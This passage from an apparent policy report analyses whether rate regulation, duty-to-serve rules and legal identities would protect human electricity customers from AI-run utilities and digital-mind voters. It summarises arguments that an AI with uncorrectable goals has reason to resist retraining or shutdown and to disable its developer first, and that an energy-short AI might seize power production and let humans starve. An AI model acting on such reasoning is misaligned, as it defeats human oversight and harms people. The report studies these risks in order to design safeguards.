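Such a rule would work only if enough commissioners were eligible to vote. Under the rule of necessity, officials with a stake in a case may decide it if nobody without one is available. The Supreme Court relied on it in *United States v. Will* (1980) to rule on federal judges' own pay. If every commissioner were a digital mind living in the district, a court could allow all of them to vote on how much of the network's cost the human households should pay. Reserving some seats for humans from outside the district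 would weaken the claim of necessity, because those commissioners would pay neither the digital minds' bills nor the human households' bills.

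## The argument that these tools would protect humans, premise by premise

Rate regulation, the duty to serve and access rights for rivals would keep the example district's household bill near $1,400 only if five premises hold:

1. AI-run suppliers obey the law, or someone can make them obey it.
2. The regulator can learn what their service really costs.
3. The regulator wants to protect humans.
4. Removing the supplier's markup is enough to keep necessities affordable.
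5. The supplier can neither leave nor let its service decay.

Each tool depends most on one premise. For both the price cap and the duty to serve, it is the fifth, but they depend on different halves of it. The matches between tools and premises below are this report's own analysis.

| Tool | Most exposed premise | How it could fail in the example district |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-service rates | The regulator can learn true costs | The commission approves $100 million of plant nobody needs |
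| Price cap | Service does not decay | The price stays under the cap while power cuts multiply |
| Duty to serve | The supplier cannot leave | The utility shows that serving houses loses money and asks to stop |
| Access for rivals | The regulator wants to protect humans | The commission ignores the cooperative, and a court defers to the commission |

All four tools also need a supplier that follows orders, and none of them lowers a price that other buyers have bid up.

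Some of these premises have already failed with human-run suppliers, as FirstEnergy's payment to a regulator and the sewage record of England's water companies show. Regulation can still save households a lot of money when the regulator is only roughly informed and fairly loyal, but not if the supplier ignores it.

### Why AIs might keep human law

If a supplier's AI is only a tool, protection depends mostly on whether its owner obeys the law, and an owner can lose money or go to prison for breaking it. A reader commenting on the post *on owning galaxies* sees a strong possibility that future AI will follow its developer's specification in the spirit the company intended. The harder case is an AI with goals that nobody chose and nobody can fully correct.

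Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes such an AI toward conflict. The AI is its developer's property, and a developer that notices it has the wrong goals will retrain it or switch it off, so the AI has reason to resist. Each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

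Their remedy is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, as corporations already can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both sides, and whichever side attacked would lose all future trades. Fighting also destroys resources. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

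Trade could continue even if AIs became better than people at every job. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees by doing it, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. For the same reason, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in something it had plenty of, such as energy.

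The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people use energy too. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize power production and let humans "starve in the dark". They add that a capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. That could help in the long run, but the utility in the example district sells electricity, and data centers there already buy four times as much of it as households do.

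*The case for AI property rights* gives a reason for AIs not to dispossess humans that would hold even if human labor were worth nothing. Forty-nine American states could strip Alaskans of about $1 trillion in property by amending the Constitution. The essay argues that the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterward. An AI that helped dispossess humans would likewise have to wonder whether it was next. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly predicts that AIs with legal rights would stay loyal to the system partly because it protects them from one another.

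Rights for AIs might also make humans richer. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AIs that keep some of what they earn will work harder and invent more, and cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18%. Even if AIs consumed half of all output, humans would have more if the economy were more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. Whether captive consumers would benefit depends on whether the supply of electricity also grows, or only the demand for it.

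### Why human law might not last

AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* points out that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. AIs might also inspect one another's minds to check who is trustworthy, which humans couldn't do. The essay imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predicts that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power anyway.

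*The case for AI property rights* replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs may have to judge one another by past behavior, as people do. It also argues that large differences in sophistication don't always lead to theft. Amazon, for example, doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But the essay accepts that its argument fails if one AI dominates all the others, if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property law, or if they settle on a rule that protects only AIs.

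The essay's own historical example makes the last possibility hard to dismiss. The essay argues that expelling the Cherokees from their treaty lands was a costly mistake for the United States because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. But the Cherokees still lost their land, while white Americans' property remained secure. Alaskans are a poor comparison because they vote in national elections and have relatives in other states. A group is in much more danger when everyone else can easily distinguish its members and few others depend on them.

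Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose protection without anyone stealing from them. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead tend to be less responsive. If AI companies paid most taxes and machines did the policing, a state could neglect humans with little harm to itself. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might also become too complicated for people to use without AI help.

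Human holdings could also shrink as a share of all wealth even if everyone obeyed the law. If total wealth grows by 10% a year and human wealth by 7%, after 25 years humans will be more than five times as rich, but their share will have halved. Something similar happened to Europe's landowners during industrialization. Many stayed comfortable, but factory owners overtook them and they lost most of their political power. A smaller share would matter a great deal for buying land and fuel if their prices kept pace with total wealth, but little for buying goods that machines can make in any quantity.

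Salib and Goldstein, who defend AI rights, have a reasonable answer to part of this. They note that foreign companies and resident noncitizens have secure contracts in countries where they can't vote, because governments gain from their business. This suggests that AIs could have property without votes, and that humans might keep their property after losing political power. But the noncitizens work and the companies invest. Humans who did neither would have to rely on AIs' fear of setting a bad precedent.

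Neither side discusses utility rates, and the best argument that AIs would obey the law supports rate regulation less than it supports property rights. A rate order limits what an owner may do with its own plant, as the elevator owners complained in *Munn*. An AI that cared about secure property would have a reason to leave a family's house and savings alone, but also a reason to fight the 14-cent price in court and in the legislature. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expects AI agents to be subject to law and also to use contracts and courts for their own purposes. The district's utility could therefore obey every law while working to repeal the ones that protect its customers. This is the author's inference, and it suggests that captive consumers are in more danger from AIs lawfully weakening their protections than from AIs breaking the law, at least while AIs still have something to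 gain from human institutions.

### Legal identities that people can sue

To enforce a law against an AI, a court has to identify it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe that one system can copy itself, hand work to other companies' models and shut the copies down before anyone investigates. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate unique to that company, and a public register would name its human owners.

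Investigators could use the certificate to find a responsible person, and the company's property would give its AI managers a reason to behave. An AI needs computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they are, so a fine that takes away computing power should deter it. The managers would also have to watch their subordinate AIs, since the company could lose its assets through one copy's carelessness.

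*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) proposes registering AI agents so that others can identify and sue whoever is accountable. Eventually that might be the agents themselves, which would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, so canceling the registration would work as an off switch. Some agents may have no owner whom authorities can reach, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares these agents to ships, which authorities can arrest and sue directly.

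A power company is already a corporation that anyone can sue, so these proposals would add less in the example district than in a market full of anonymous agents. They would still help the commission find out whether the utility, its parent or a data center's AI had ordered a particular power cut. Seizure also works better against a utility than against a ship, because the utility can't move its wires out of reach. Canceling a registration works less well as an off switch when the utility is the only supplier, because 20,000 households would lose power unless someone else could run the network that night.

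Fines need similar care, because if the commission fined the utility $10 million and then let it recover the money through rates, each household would pay $100 of the penalty. Slow enforcement could also make defiance profitable. If the utility defied the commission and charged households 40 cents, and they used as much power as before, it would collect an extra $52 million a year. If the worst the state could do was eventually take the shareholders' $200 million, defiance would be profitable if enforcement took more than about four years, and NTE's dispute with Duke lasted six and a half years.

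Salib and Goldstein would make AIs keep records of how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their models. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, because violations often do no immediate harm. A utility that erased its planning records, for example, would hurt nobody that day. *Against Coercion* would weaken these penalties by giving an AI inalienable ownership of its model and the computing power it needs to exist. A court presumably couldn't seize that computing power to pay a fine, and a data center's operator might argue that nobody could cut its electricity to keep houses supplied.

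### How one failure leads to another

Suppose each of the five premises has a 90% chance of holding. If they are independent, there is a 59% chance that all five hold and a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five fail. If a single cause decides them all, those chances are 90% and 10%. Dependence therefore makes full protection more likely, but it also makes one protection less likely to survive when another fails.

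An energy shortage is the clearest common cause. It raises the regulated price even if the regulator is honest. Salib and Goldstein themselves say it also removes an AI's reason to trade with people. Selling the households' power to data centers then becomes more profitable for the utility, and digital voters have more to gain from allowing it.

A regulator that is disloyal to consumers can approve high prices, which lets the supplier overcharge households while obeying the law. Whether the supplier obeys depends on what the regulator knows, because penalties don't deter violations that nobody can detect.

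Repairing one premise can make the argument depend more on another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state supports people who have lost their wages, those people depend on the state while it depends less on them. A tax-funded electricity payment has the same weakness. It makes power affordable only while the legislature keeps funding it, so it helps least where the electorate has stopped caring about human customers.

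### Three settings for the example district

The three settings below and the judgments about which tool fails first in each are the author's analysis. In all three settings, the utility obeys every order it receives.

If the regulators and voters are human, cost-of-service review probably fails first. The commissioners want low bills, but the utility writes the forecasts and has the only good model of the network. If it persuades them to approve unnecessary plant, every household pays more and nobody notices anything wrong. A price cap would hold up better between resets, because the commission wouldn't need to know the utility's costs until the next reset. The duty to serve would last longest, because anyone can see when a house has no power. American access law would do little for the cooperative here, more because of *Trinko* than because of AI.

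Suppose digital minds hold three of the commission's five seats. They find padded costs that humans missed, so the total bill falls. But if they vote to divide network costs by peak use, the household price rises to 18 cents and the data centers' price falls to 13. A cap on the average price wouldn't prevent this, because the average would still be 14 cents, so households would need their own cap.

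In the last setting, every commissioner is digital, as are 160,000 of the district's 200,000 voters. The duty to serve is likely to fail first, though limits on food warehouse fees might end even sooner because digital minds don't need food. Only houses use the low-voltage local wires, which cost $12 million a year. If all customers share that cost equally per kilowatt-hour, each digital voter pays $60 a year for wires that only humans need. The legislature could end this cost sharing, or repeal the rule that reserves power for homes in a shortage.

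Cost review would last longest in that setting, because digital voters want cheap power too. But it would protect humans only while everyone paid similar rates. Suppose the legislature let the utility charge 40 cents to households only, then taxed away the extra $52 million and divided it equally among all voters. Each digital voter would gain $260 a year, while each human voter would lose $1,040 after receiving the same payment.

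The district doesn't have to end up with such an electorate. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs, but they oppose a right to reproduce, because AIs could copy themselves until they vastly outnumbered humans. Their case for property rights doesn't require giving AIs the right to vote or to reproduce.

### Six safeguards compared

The following comparison is also the author's analysis.

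| Safeguard | Premise it is meant to secure | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission seats reserved for humans | The regulator wants to protect humans | A digital majority, or a bribed human |
| Price formula fixed in statute | The regulator wants to protect humans | A sharp change in costs, or a new statute |
| Cost audits by unrelated models | The regulator can learn true costs | Mistakes that all the models share |
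| Funded advocate for human customers | The regulator wants to protect humans | A commission that listens and rules against them |
| Right to sue in an outside court | The supplier obeys the law | Delay, or judges who depend on the same voters |
| Human ownership of the wires | The supplier can't leave or let service decay | Expensive power, or software only the AI understands |

None of the six makes power affordable when fuel is scarce. To afford it then, households need either old power plants reserved for them or enough income to pay what other buyers pay.

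Seats reserved for humans help most on a commission that also has digital members, and only if they carry a veto. Without one, two humans on a five-member commission would lose every vote that split along human and digital lines. Requiring the human members' consent to raise households' share of costs would protect households even if humans held only two seats. It wouldn't protect them if the human members took bribes, as Sam Randazzo, a former chair of Ohio's utility commission, was accused of doing.

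A price formula in a statute removes the commission's discretion, which prevents both unfair increases and justified adjustments. If the law fixed the household price at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour and AI cut the cost to 8.3 cents, each household would overpay by $570 a year. If fuel prices tripled, the utility would run out of money, and its owners could invoke the constitutional minimum for rates. The formula would work better as a default, with household prices following inflation and a public fuel index unless the commission proves that a different price is fair. A hostile commission would then have to justify an increase in public, though a hostile legislature could still rewrite the formula.

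Audits by unrelated models suit the case where human regulators face an AI-run supplier, because those regulators lack knowledge. Arbel and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require developers to train AIs in varied ways, so that the AIs don't all acquire the same goals. Such a rule might also give auditors different blind spots. Hadfield would have governments license competing private regulators and let each company choose one. For a monopoly utility, the commission should choose instead, because the utility would have an incentive to pick the auditor least likely to find problems. Audits would add least with a digital electorate, which would already be checking the total bill for its own benefit.

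An advocate and an outside court would protect households better together than either would alone. The change to peak shares costs each household $400 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but it costs all households together $8 million a year. A fee of $20 per household would give the advocate $400,000 a year to bring such cases. The court should be able to freeze the old price and standard of service until it decides, since otherwise the utility gains from every month of delay. As in Shaw and Coal Run, the judges must not answer to the people whose conduct they are judging. If digital minds made up most of the national electorate as well, a federal court might be no more independent than the district's own commission.

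Owning the wires depends less on a friendly regulator than the other safeguards do. If the households owned the network, no outside owner could abandon it, and they could decide how often to trim the trees. They could also buy power from the cooperative's solar farm or any other generator that could reach them. But the network accounts for only about $400 of the $1,400 bill, so they would still need protection from whoever sold them the rest.

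The most promising reason for AIs to obey human law is to keep their own property safe. This also favors ownership, because it gives an AI more reason to respect a cooperative's title to its wires than to accept a limit on its own prices. But title would give little protection to owners who couldn't operate their network without the supplier's AI. The cooperative would need repair crews and simple controls that worked without that AI. If these cost an extra $1 million a year, each household would pay $50, far less than the $2,600 it could lose.
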